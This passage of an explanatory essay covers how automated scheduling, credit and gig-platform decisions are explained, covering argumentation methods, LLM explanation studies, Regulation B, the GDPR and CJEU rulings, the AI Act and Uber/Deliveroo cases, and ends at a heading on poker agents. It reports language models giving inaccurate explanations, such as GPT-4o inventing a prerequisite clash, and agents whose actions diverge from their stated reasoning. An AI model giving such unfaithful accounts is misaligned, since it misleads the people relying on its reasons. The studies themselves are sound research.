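Formal argumentation is another way to derive reasons from constraints. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) treats each possible assignment, such as "Nurse A does task 1", as an argument. Two arguments attack each other if they give the same task to different nurses. A schedule is feasible exactly when its arguments don't attack each other and together attack every argument left out. If a manager proposes a schedule that gives task 1 to two nurses, the program can cite the attack between those assignments as the reason the schedule is infeasible.

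The method can also find simple improvements. Suppose one nurse finishes after ten hours and another after six. Moving a three-hour task from the first to the second would let both finish within nine hours. A schedule that passes these checks may still not be optimal, because Čyras, Letsios and colleagues limited the method to checks that a computer can do quickly.

### Language models as narrators

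Templates produce stiff sentences and can answer only the questions their designers expected. A language model can answer almost any question, but it may get the answer wrong. In *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems*, Powell and Riccardi (2025) tested GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1 on ten benchmark schedules, from 15 jobs on 15 machines to 30 jobs on 20 machines. The models received tables of start times and durations and answered questions about swapping jobs or changing durations, such as "Can the duration of job a on machine c be increased by z minutes?" Each answer had to begin with yes or no and then explain why.

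| Measure | GPT-4 | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes or no, all questions | 59% | 35% |
| Swaps | 67% | 17% |
| Increases | 60% | 33% |
| Decreases | 49% | 57% |
| "Completeness", from 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Random guessing would get about 50% correct. The completeness scores are nearly perfect because they measure whether an answer repeats the job and machine numbers from the question and uses similar wording, which a wrong answer can also do.

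Powell and Riccardi used an algorithm to check each yes-or-no answer, but nobody checked the reason that followed. "No, because it would overlap with job 7" counted as correct if the change was impossible, even if job 7 had nothing to do with it. The prompt's sample answers were vague, and one mentioned "an overlap in other jobs" without identifying any. A template filled from a solver's output would have to include the number of the conflicting job.

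These models are old, but newer ones also make mistakes with scheduling constraints. *SCHEDBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced schedules without any violations for 61.5% of problems described in words. On two sets of nurse-rostering problems, its rates were 63.8% and 91.2%. The benchmark tests whether models can make schedules rather than explain them, but a model that misses a constraint is also unreliable at explaining why a request failed.

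A safer design uses the solver to find the reasons and the language model only to write them up. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) does this for university degree plans and project schedules. The program adds the user's alternative to the problem and requires a result at least as good as the original. If that is impossible, the solver extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and GPT-4o turns them into a paragraph.

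The solver's check matters most when the alternative is just as good. In one example, a student asks why a programming course isn't in semester 3. The solver finds no conflict because the plan would be equally good with the course there, so the right answer is that the student could take it then. GPT-4o, given only the plan and the course data, answered as if the course couldn't go in semester 3 and cited a nonexistent clash with the prerequisites of other courses.

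A language model that is given the right reasons may still leave some out of its explanation. When GPT-4o explained degree plans from a plain list of the conflicting constraints, it mentioned an average of 64% of them, compared with 84% when it was given a graph of how the constraints were connected. These omissions matter because removing any constraint from a minimal set makes the conflict disappear, so an explanation that leaves one out doesn't prove that the alternative fails. Lera-Leri and colleagues' completeness score also doesn't penalise reasons that the model adds. The text was also hard to read, with a readability score that corresponds to about 21 years of formal education.

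Using a solver doesn't remove the choice of which reasons to present, either. One question can have many minimal conflict sets, and the commercial solver that Lera-Leri and colleagues used returns one of them using its own shortcuts, which may not be the smallest.

*TRACE-CS* (2024), a course-scheduling system, divides the work in a similar way. It uses logic to generate the explanation and a language model to interpret the question and polish the wording. The polished text still needs to be checked. If a model rewrote Ana's explanation, software could easily confirm that the text mentioned the two desks and the working group, but an added reason, such as a claim that Ana had asked too late, would be harder to detect. A fixed template avoids this problem because it can include only reasons the solver supplied.

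## Credit refusals and the legal duty to give the real reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to give specific reasons or explain how to get them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, imposes this duty whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of an automated credit decision under data protection law, and the AI Act adds a further right. Both US and EU law require something close to a faithful rationale, but several lists of reasons can be true of the same refusal, and neither fully settles which list the applicant should get.

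### What an American lender has to tell the applicant

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, describes the notice. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* from America's Credit Unions, the lender must either give its specific reasons in writing or offer to provide them within 30 days if the applicant asks within 60 days. Citing its "internal standards" isn't enough.

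The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant once it has all the information it normally uses. The reasons it gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help.

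The commentary applies this accuracy requirement to several situations in which a lender might prefer a different reason:

- A scoring system counts the age of the applicant's car, and this was a main reason for the refusal. The lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.
- One fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal. The lender must name that fact.
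- The applicant passes the scoring stage, but a loan officer then refuses the loan. The reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used some of the same factors. If the score falls in a grey area and an officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both stages.
- The application has gaps, but the lender had enough information to decide. It can't give "incomplete application" as the reason.
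- The lender used a credit report. It can't simply tell the applicant so, or list what lowered their credit score. If it refused the loan because of overdue debts, it has to name the overdue debts.

If a lender refuses credit because of a car's age, the CFPB requires it to give that reason, even though it sounds like a mistake. The dishwasher agent's explanation that "that time came first in the list" also sounds like a mistake, but both reasons are faithful.

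Under the commentary, the reasons must be accurate but don't need much detail. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also doesn't have to tell the applicant how close they came to approval or what would have changed the decision.

### From a score to a list of reasons

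Suppose a lender's scorecard gives points for five factors, the cutoff is 190 and an applicant scores 160. All the numbers here are invented:

| Factor | Maximum points | Applicant's points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 20 | 20 |
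| Time at current address | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 280 | 160 | 120 |

The simplest method is to rank the factors by points lost and report the top few. Lenders often keep a standard phrase, known as a reason code, for each factor. If this lender reports three reasons, the applicant will read "share of credit limit in use", "payment record" and "length of credit history".

This method compares the applicant with a perfect one, and few real applicants are perfect. The CFPB's commentary describes two other comparisons. A lender can use the average points of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the cutoff, or the average points of all applicants. In both cases, it ranks the factors by this gap:

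gap for a factor = the group's average points − the applicant's points

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 65 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 35 | 47 | 12 | 51 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 34 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Recent applications for credit | 20 | 26 | 6 | 28 | 8 |
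| Time at current address | 20 | 20 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Total | 160 | 192 | 32 | 218 | 58 |

The applicant's payment record is the top reason for refusal when the lender compares the applicant with everyone, but it drops to fourth when the comparison is with people who only just passed, so a list of three reasons would leave it out. In this example, people who only just pass tend to have imperfect payment records too, so the applicant's doesn't stand out.

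The CFPB permits both methods but forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. The comparison group determines whether the payment record is a principal reason, and the applicant never learns which group the lender used. A lender that listed four reasons would name the same four under both methods, in a different order. But if the lender considered dozens of factors, a longer list might not solve the problem.

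Applicants are most likely to ask what would have got them the loan, and neither comparison shows that. This applicant needed 30 more points. Using less of their credit limit could have earned up to 35, and a perfect payment record would have earned exactly 30. A longer credit history could have added at most 25, so an applicant who acted on that reason alone could wait years and still be refused.

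### When the factors interact

A scorecard assigns points to each factor separately. It is harder to say how much each factor contributed in a more complex model, where the effect of one can depend on another.

Suppose a model gives 240 points to an applicant with a clean file, and the lender refuses anyone below 200. Late payments always lower the score by 25 points. Heavy use of a credit limit alone subtracts 10, and a short credit history alone subtracts 5, but the two together subtract 50. An applicant with all three problems therefore scores 240 − 25 − 50 = 165.

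A lender could rank these problems in at least three ways. It could start with the clean file and add one problem at a time, or start with the applicant's file and remove one at a time. It could also calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory and average each problem's effect over every possible order of adding the problems. Heavy use lowers the score by 10 points if it is added before the short history and by 45 if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so the Shapley value of heavy use is 27.5 points.

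| Method | Late payments | Heavy use of limit | Short history | Top two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one problem to a clean file | 25 | 10 | 5 | Late payments, heavy use |
| Remove one problem from the applicant's file | 25 | 45 | 40 | Heavy use, short history |
| Shapley values | 25 | 27.5 | 22.5 | Heavy use, late payments |

The three methods each rank the applicant's problems differently, although all of them describe the same model correctly. Only the Shapley values add up to the 75 points the applicant lost, which makes them attractive for dividing the loss among the problems. But they rank late payments above short history, even though the applicant would have scored 205 and passed without the short history, and only 190 without the late payments, which is still too low for the loan. The method that removes one problem at a time suits an applicant who wants to know what to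 change, but its numbers add up to 110, so they can't be shares of the loss. All three sets of numbers could change if the lender started from an average file instead of a clean one.

The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of its two comparisons. This test is hard to apply here because the model has no separate score for heavy use that a lender could compare with an average. A lender could try several methods and report whichever reasons were least likely to cause complaints, much as a rostering system can choose the most convincing of several true explanations. Requiring the lender to choose its method and comparison group in advance, and to keep a record of both, would make this harder.

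### Two withdrawn circulars and a surviving rule

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, documents that explain how it reads the law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately.

In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders that use AI may not rely on the checklist in its sample notice when the listed reasons don't fit. Compliance Alliance reproduces an example from Regulation B itself. If a lender considers only references from banks, it should write "insufficient bank references", not the checklist's broader "insufficient credit references". Otherwise, the applicant might send a reference from a shop, which the lender would ignore.

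The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty the circulars described remains because it comes from the ECOA and Regulation B. The regulation's commentary still requires accurate reasons and contains no exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have an official statement of how the CFPB would apply the rule to AI, and applicants can no longer cite one.

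The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes that took effect on 21 July, none of them to the notices. In one of these changes, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test" and declared that the ECOA does not cover disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that harm a protected group more than others. As a result, if a notice reveals that a lender relied on such a practice, the applicant has a weaker basis for a challenge under federal rules.

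### What counts as meaningful information in Europe

When software makes a decision about someone without human involvement, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the decision's significance and expected consequences. For years, academics disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

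A dispute over a phone contract largely settled the question. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. She had failed an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, even though her credit score was good. She asked how the agency had reached its result, and a court in Vienna eventually asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to tell her.

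The CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 in February 2025. Its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". Paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. As in the American commentary, the word "actually" matters because a general description of how credit scoring works might be true and clear without explaining what happened to CK.

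Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the ruling as requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles instead of disclosure of the algorithm. A formula or a list of every computational step doesn't meet the standard, because most people couldn't use it to work out which of their data had counted and how. Even the five-factor scorecard above would be of little use to an applicant who had its point values but not their own data. The complete formula for a model with thousands of parameters would be perfectly faithful but almost unreadable.

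*The Hollow Explanation*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), reports that the Court thought it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the applicant with 165 points, the lender could write: "With a longer credit history, you would have passed. Without the late payments, you would still have been refused." It could check both statements by running the model again. This avoids the argument over how much each factor contributed to the refusal, but the lender still has to choose which changes to report. For example, using less of the credit limit would also have been enough to pass, and the applicant could do that much sooner than build a longer credit history.

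Some researchers doubt that such explanations give people what the Court promised. SmarterArticles reports that Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". It also reports that three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. For example, if a model unfairly takes 25 points off everyone who has moved house recently, an accurate explanation will report the penalty but won't show that it is unjustified. To judge that, someone would need to know whether people who have moved recently repay less often. The explanation still helps an applicant who hasn't moved, because it reveals that the agency has the wrong address.

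### Who owes the explanation, and what they may keep secret

CK brought her claim against the agency that had scored her, not the phone company that had turned her away. This fits the Court's December 2023 decision in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender gives it a determining role. The agency is also better placed to explain a score than a company that only bought the result. American law instead requires the lender to give specific reasons, and to obtain accurate ones even if it uses someone else's score.

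Agencies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that an agency that believes the information contains a trade secret, or protected data about other people, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and datenschutz notizen identifies section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act as one of them.

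This problem is less serious under Regulation B, because the lender names factors without revealing their weights. A competitor could learn little from "length of residence", but the lack of detail that avoids the conflict also keeps the applicant from learning much.

Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives consumer borrowers a separate right to ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. According to SmarterArticles, this right starts on 20 November 2026. It covers any assessment that involves automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

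### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a third right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made about them using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). So are some systems that employers use, and platform workers also have separate rights.

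Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a refused borrower will often have to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 could still help when a person makes the final decision and the score plays too small a part for the GDPR to apply.

The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the current timetable, under which the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. A July 2026 law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed, so formally it already applies.

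Article 86 may not yet cover many lenders in practice. Under its amended Article 111(2), the European Union's AI Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before the main rules start to apply only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Read literally, this excludes every credit-scoring system now in use until someone significantly redesigns it after 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A court might interpret the rules to give Article 86 some effect before December 2027, since lawmakers did not postpone that article. Until a court does, an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

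### How the rules compare

| | Regulation B | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The lender | Whoever controls the automated decision, including a scoring agency | The organisation that uses the AI system |
| When | With the notice, normally within 30 days of a complete application, or later on request | On request, within one month, with a possible extension of two more | On request, with no deadline in the article |
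| Content | The principal reasons | Which personal data the system used, and how | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Accuracy | Factors "actually considered or scored" | Procedure and principles "actually applied" | "Clear and meaningful", with no separate accuracy test |
| Enforcement | Regulators and private lawsuits | Data protection authorities and courts, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Penalties set by each member state |

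The American notice has a practical advantage, because applicants learn of their right to reasons without having to know the law. The European explanation should be more useful, but getting one can take years. The Vienna court referred CK's case in February 2022, according to the CJEU's judgment, and waited three years for an answer. The European rules may also change, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that the EU's institutions were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR.

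Enforcing accuracy is difficult under any of these laws, because an applicant sees the reasons but not the model. "Length of credit history" looks the same on a notice whether it lowered the applicant's score by 50 points or had no effect. An inspector with access to the model could change that factor, run the application again and see whether the score changed. To detect a missing reason, the inspector would also have to test the factors the lender didn't mention.

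In November 2026, the campaign group Better Markets criticised new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's objection that the guidance doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision that lenders make with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, so the audits would add more than the guarantee, because they could test whether the reasons on the notices match what the models did.

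States are taking on some of the enforcement. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, Steptoe expects the legal risk to lenders to shift from federal supervision to state enforcement and private lawsuits. It cites a 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender that the state had accused of using AI models that could disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

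Colorado will go further than Regulation B on one point. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A customer who finds someone else's unpaid debt in the data will be able to challenge the refusal without knowing how the model works. If the data are correct, the customer will still depend on the bank to say which data affected the decision.

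## Explaining shift and dispatch decisions to platform workers

Delivery riders and taxi drivers who find work through an app depend on its software for shifts and fares, and sometimes for access to their accounts. Courts in Italy and the Netherlands have examined what the companies that run these apps told workers, and a 2024 EU directive sets out what such companies, known as platforms, must explain.

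### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book the following week's shifts in an online calendar every Monday. According to the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2020), a court order dated 31 December 2020, two statistics determined when the calendar opened for each rider. "Reliability" fell when a rider booked a shift but didn't log in within 15 minutes of its start. "Participation" depended on how often the rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday. Riders who got in later could book only the shifts that others had left:

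| Calendar opened | Riders | Hours one rider said he could usually book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Best 15% | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | One or two, sometimes none |

Three trade unions sued, arguing that the ranking punished strikers. A rider who joined a strike missed a booked shift, lost points and had less choice of work afterwards. Riders could not avoid this by logging in from home, because the app checked that they were in the delivery zone. Cancelling early would have protected their score, but it would also have given Deliveroo time to find replacements, which would have defeated the purpose of the strike.

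Deliveroo's software recorded that a rider had missed a shift, but not why. It treated someone who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child the same as someone who didn't feel like working. The judge ruled that this was indirect discrimination, which is when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo's own witness said that staff restored riders' statistics after certain accidents or system crashes, so the company could have made exceptions. The judge concluded that ignoring every other reason was deliberate.

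### A disputed rule about late cancellations

Deliveroo told the court that riders could cancel a shift at any time before it began without affecting their statistics. But it warned riders on its website that if they cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice, the day would count among the 14 working days used to calculate their statistics, which might lower them. Its witness at first denied that late cancellations affected reliability, but conceded that they could occasionally lower participation.

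Deliveroo never disclosed the formula, but a moving 14-day window could produce this effect. Suppose participation is the number of peak evenings a rider worked in her last 14 working days, and she has worked six. At 13:00 on Saturday, she cancels a shift that starts at 20:00. Saturday now counts as a working day even though she didn't work, and the oldest day drops out of the window. If she worked a peak evening that day, her participation falls to five. If she had cancelled on Friday morning, Saturday wouldn't have counted and her participation would have stayed at six.

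One rider testified that a late cancellation had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him into the 17:00 group. But according to Deliveroo's website, cancelled shifts didn't affect reliability. Without the formula, the court couldn't determine whether they did.

This uncertainty counted against Deliveroo. In Italian discrimination cases, claimants must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then disprove it. The judge held that Deliveroo should have explained how it calculated the statistics, because only Deliveroo knew. The judge also found that late cancellations could harm riders, at least through participation. An accurate account would have let the court test Deliveroo's defence, but it wouldn't have made the ranking lawful, because missed shifts alone were enough to penalise strikers. Carinci's *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale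 nell'ordinamento italiano* describes bans on discrimination as a powerful way to make employers reveal how their algorithms work.

Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking in November 2020. The Tribunale di Bologna ordered it to pay the unions 50,000 euros and publish the ruling on its website. The title of IREL's case summary, *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), calls an algorithm named Frank discriminatory. But Deliveroo had told the court that Frank assigned orders and did not handle shift bookings, and the court ruled only on the booking system. When several programs affect a rider's work, an explanation should identify the one that made the decision.

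### The Uber and Ola judgments

Drivers for Uber and Ola, another taxi app, used the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe the ruling as the first by a Dutch court to recognize such a right. The automated decision concerned deductions from drivers' earnings, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola Cabs* by the drivers' union ADCU.

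The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in three judgments on 4 April 2023. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) analyzes all three, and *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, covers the deactivations. Together they describe most of these results. TaxiPoint reports those on Ola's scores and the internal profiles.

| Decision or data | Result on appeal |
|---|---|
| Uber's matching of drivers with passengers | Automated, so Uber had to explain it |
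| Uber's calculation of fares in advance | Automated, so Uber had to explain it |
| Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles, used to allocate work and fares | Automated, so Ola had to explain their use |
| Internal driver profiles and performance tags | Drivers had a right to see them |
| Uber's deactivation of three drivers for suspected fraud | Automated, so Uber had to explain it |
| Uber's deactivation of a fourth driver, after an interview | Not fully automated, so the request failed |

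Uber argued that people had made the deactivation decisions. Its software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then reviewed each case. But Uber couldn't show how the reviewers had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation judgment, the court saw little sign that the review was more than "a purely symbolic act". For the fourth driver, an interview made real human involvement plausible.

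When a decision was automated, the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and how much weight each carried "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. For example, a company might have to say that its matching system gives distance more weight than a driver's rating, without publishing the formula.

Metikoš criticises the Dutch court for limiting the right to fully automated decisions. The GDPR grants the information "at least" in those cases, which could mean other cases are covered too. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority granted a request about a decision that wasn't fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company could avoid explaining an influential score by having a person make the final decision. The EU Court of Justice's later SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap for scores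 that play a determining role.

### What Uber disclosed afterwards

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The case concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK.

The dispute was mainly about the automated flags that had triggered the human reviews, according to a news report, *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023). A driver who is told only that "our team reviewed your account" still doesn't know why the software flagged it. The court did accept Uber's explanation to one driver, which described a rule about cancellation fees. This suggests a company can adequately explain a fraud flag without publishing its whole detection system.

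The Dutch data protection authority also found that Uber automatically deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022 without telling them enough about it. VinciWorks, a compliance training company, reports that Uber disputes the decision and plans to appeal.

Uber drivers launched a class action in Amsterdam on 2 September 2026, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"*. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises their claim that Uber unlawfully automates pay and the allocation of rides, and that drivers don't know which data it uses or how the data affect their income. The claimants' economists estimate that hourly earnings fell for 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset, who lost an average of 7,508 euros a year. No court has yet tested these allegations or preliminary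 estimates.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't avoid explaining a score by adding a human reviewer. Its rules on algorithms also protect self-employed people. The main duties are:

| Situation | What the platform owes the worker |
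|---|---|
| By the first working day, before relevant changes, and on request | A written account of the types of decision, the data and main parameters, their relative importance, and the grounds for serious decisions such as suspension |
| Any decision that an automated system takes or supports | An oral or written explanation without undue delay, and a contact person who can discuss the reasons |
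| Restricting, suspending or closing an account, refusing payment, or changing contractual status or other essential terms | A written statement of reasons, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect |
| A request to review a decision | A precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks |

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The contact person must have the training and authority for the job, and must be able to clarify the reasons "having led to the decision". Because that wording refers to causes, the reasons given must be faithful to how the decision was made.

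The directive doesn't specify whether a platform that refuses a worker a shift must provide a written statement or only an explanation on request. Its preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. Making a rider wait until 17:00 to book could fit that definition, but a shift already being full probably would not. The preamble also extends the right to an explanation to "the lack of a decision", which would help a driver who has been online all evening without receiving an offer.

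A platform must reply to a worker's request for review within two weeks of the request, but it must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of making the decision. The correction can therefore be due before the reply. If a driver requests a review ten days after a suspension, any correction is due four days later, and the reply is due ten days after that.

The right to an explanation and review under Article 11 also has an exception for "business users", a category in an earlier EU regulation for traders who reach consumers through online platforms. A platform might argue that some self-employed drivers belong in this category.

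Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a rider in any country that missed the deadline would still have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. Courts must interpret that national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

### An explanation for a refused shift

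Suppose a platform with 500 riders uses a ranking like Deliveroo's. The rider who cancelled on a Saturday afternoon now wants another Saturday shift and can't get one. The directive and the two sets of rulings suggest an explanation like this, with invented details:

| Field | What the rider would read | Could a court check it against system logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | You did not get the shift on Saturday 19 December, 20:00 to 22:00, in the central zone. | Yes |
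| Immediate cause | All 40 places were taken by 15:20 on Monday 7 December. Your calendar opened at 17:00. | Yes, from the booking times |
| Rule | Riders ranked 1 to 75 book from 11:00, those ranked 76 to 200 from 15:00, and everyone else from 17:00. | Yes, from the program's settings that day |
| Your data | You ranked 210th. You worked five peak evenings in your last 14 working days, and your reliability was 96%. | Yes, by recalculating the scores |
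| Event that lowered your rank | On 28 November, you cancelled a shift seven hours before it began. | Yes |
| Effect of that event | Without the cancellation, you would have ranked 185th and could have booked from 15:00, when 12 places were left. | Yes, by running the ranking again |
| Your reason | You told us you were ill. The ranking did not take this into account. | Partly: the logs can show the message and whether the program used it, but not the illness |
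| Purpose of the rule | We rank riders so that enough of them work at busy times. | No |
| What you can change | Send us a medical certificate and we will correct your score. | Partly: the logs can show whether staff have corrected scores before |
| Contact and review | You can call a named member of staff or ask for a written review, which we will answer within two weeks. | Partly: the logs can show response times, but not whether the contact has real authority |

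The field on the effect of the cancellation is the best evidence of whether the explanation is faithful. If the rider would have ranked 205th without the cancellation, she still cancelled late, but that isn't why she had to wait until 17:00. Even an accurate rerun of the ranking without the cancellation can't prove that she would have got the shift, because the last 12 places went to whoever booked first.

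To rerun the ranking, the platform needs the program, its settings and every rider's scores as they were that Monday. The directive allows courts to order platforms to disclose evidence in their control, but its articles on algorithms don't expressly require platforms to keep such a record. A platform that overwrites its scores each week might have no such record to disclose.

A claim about the rule's purpose needs evidence from outside the logs, such as figures on late deliveries. Deliveroo only asserted that its aim was legitimate, and the Bologna judge found this insufficient.

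The directive bans platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's health or trade union membership, so a platform shouldn't try to guess why a rider cancelled. It could let riders enter a reason, and ask for proof only from those who want their score corrected.

### Secrecy, gaming and other people's data

Platforms object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Uber relied on an exception to the GDPR's right of access, but BDK Advokati reports that the court applied the exception only to copies of personal data, not to information about automated decisions. Uber also hadn't shown that it needed to withhold everything. Metikoš notes that the companies could have protected their secrets by giving partial information. Under the directive, courts can order platforms to disclose confidential evidence, as long as the courts have ways to protect it.

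A second objection is that workers will game any criteria they know. Uber and Ola argued that explaining their fraud detection would help people evade it. The court found that withholding the information was disproportionate given the harm of unexplained dismissals and discipline, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

The objection that workers will game the rules if they know them is stronger for fraud detection than for shift rankings. If software flags drivers who collect five cancellation fees in a day, a dishonest driver who knows that number can stop at four. The platform can reduce this risk by telling all drivers that it checks for unusual cancellation fees, and telling an accused driver which trips looked suspicious. But a rider who raises a reliability score by turning up on time is doing what the platform wants. Deliveroo told riders how to keep their reliability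 at 100%.

A way to game a criterion can also show that it measures the wrong thing. Deliveroo argued that a sick or striking rider could protect their score by logging in and not delivering any orders. The judge rejected this because the rider would still have had to travel to the delivery zone. But Deliveroo's argument implies that a rider could keep a good reliability score without doing any work.

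Explanations can also expose other people's data. In 2021, the District Court let Uber blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, feared this would make it harder for drivers to check their fares. The court also required Uber to disclose individual trip ratings without identifying the passengers, ADCU reports.

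Colleagues' data need similar protection. The rider in the example learns how many people booked before her, but not who they were or why they ranked higher. In a zone with only three riders, even a rank could reveal a colleague's record, so the platform might have to give only the rider's own score and the cutoff. A court could still check the full ranking confidentially. A rostering system can likewise choose the explanation that discloses the fewest private constraints.

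## Poker agents whose stated rule and stated decision disagree

An agent's stated decision may not follow from its stated reasons, or its action may not match its stated decision. When two household agents correctly stated a 06:30 charging deadline and then missed it, nobody could tell which step had failed. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) measured the two steps separately in language models playing Texas Hold'em poker.

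Poker is useful for this because software can compute a reference action for every decision. A hand's equity is the share of the pot it would win on average if the betting stopped. Pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that payment. Staying in therefore makes money on average when equity is higher than the pot odds.

Wang's simulator estimated equity by playing out each hand 500 times. It then applied a rule: fold (give up the hand) if equity is below the pot odds, raise (increase the bet) if equity is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). Wang treats this rule as a fixed benchmark, not as the best way to play.

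### One decision, two ways of reading it

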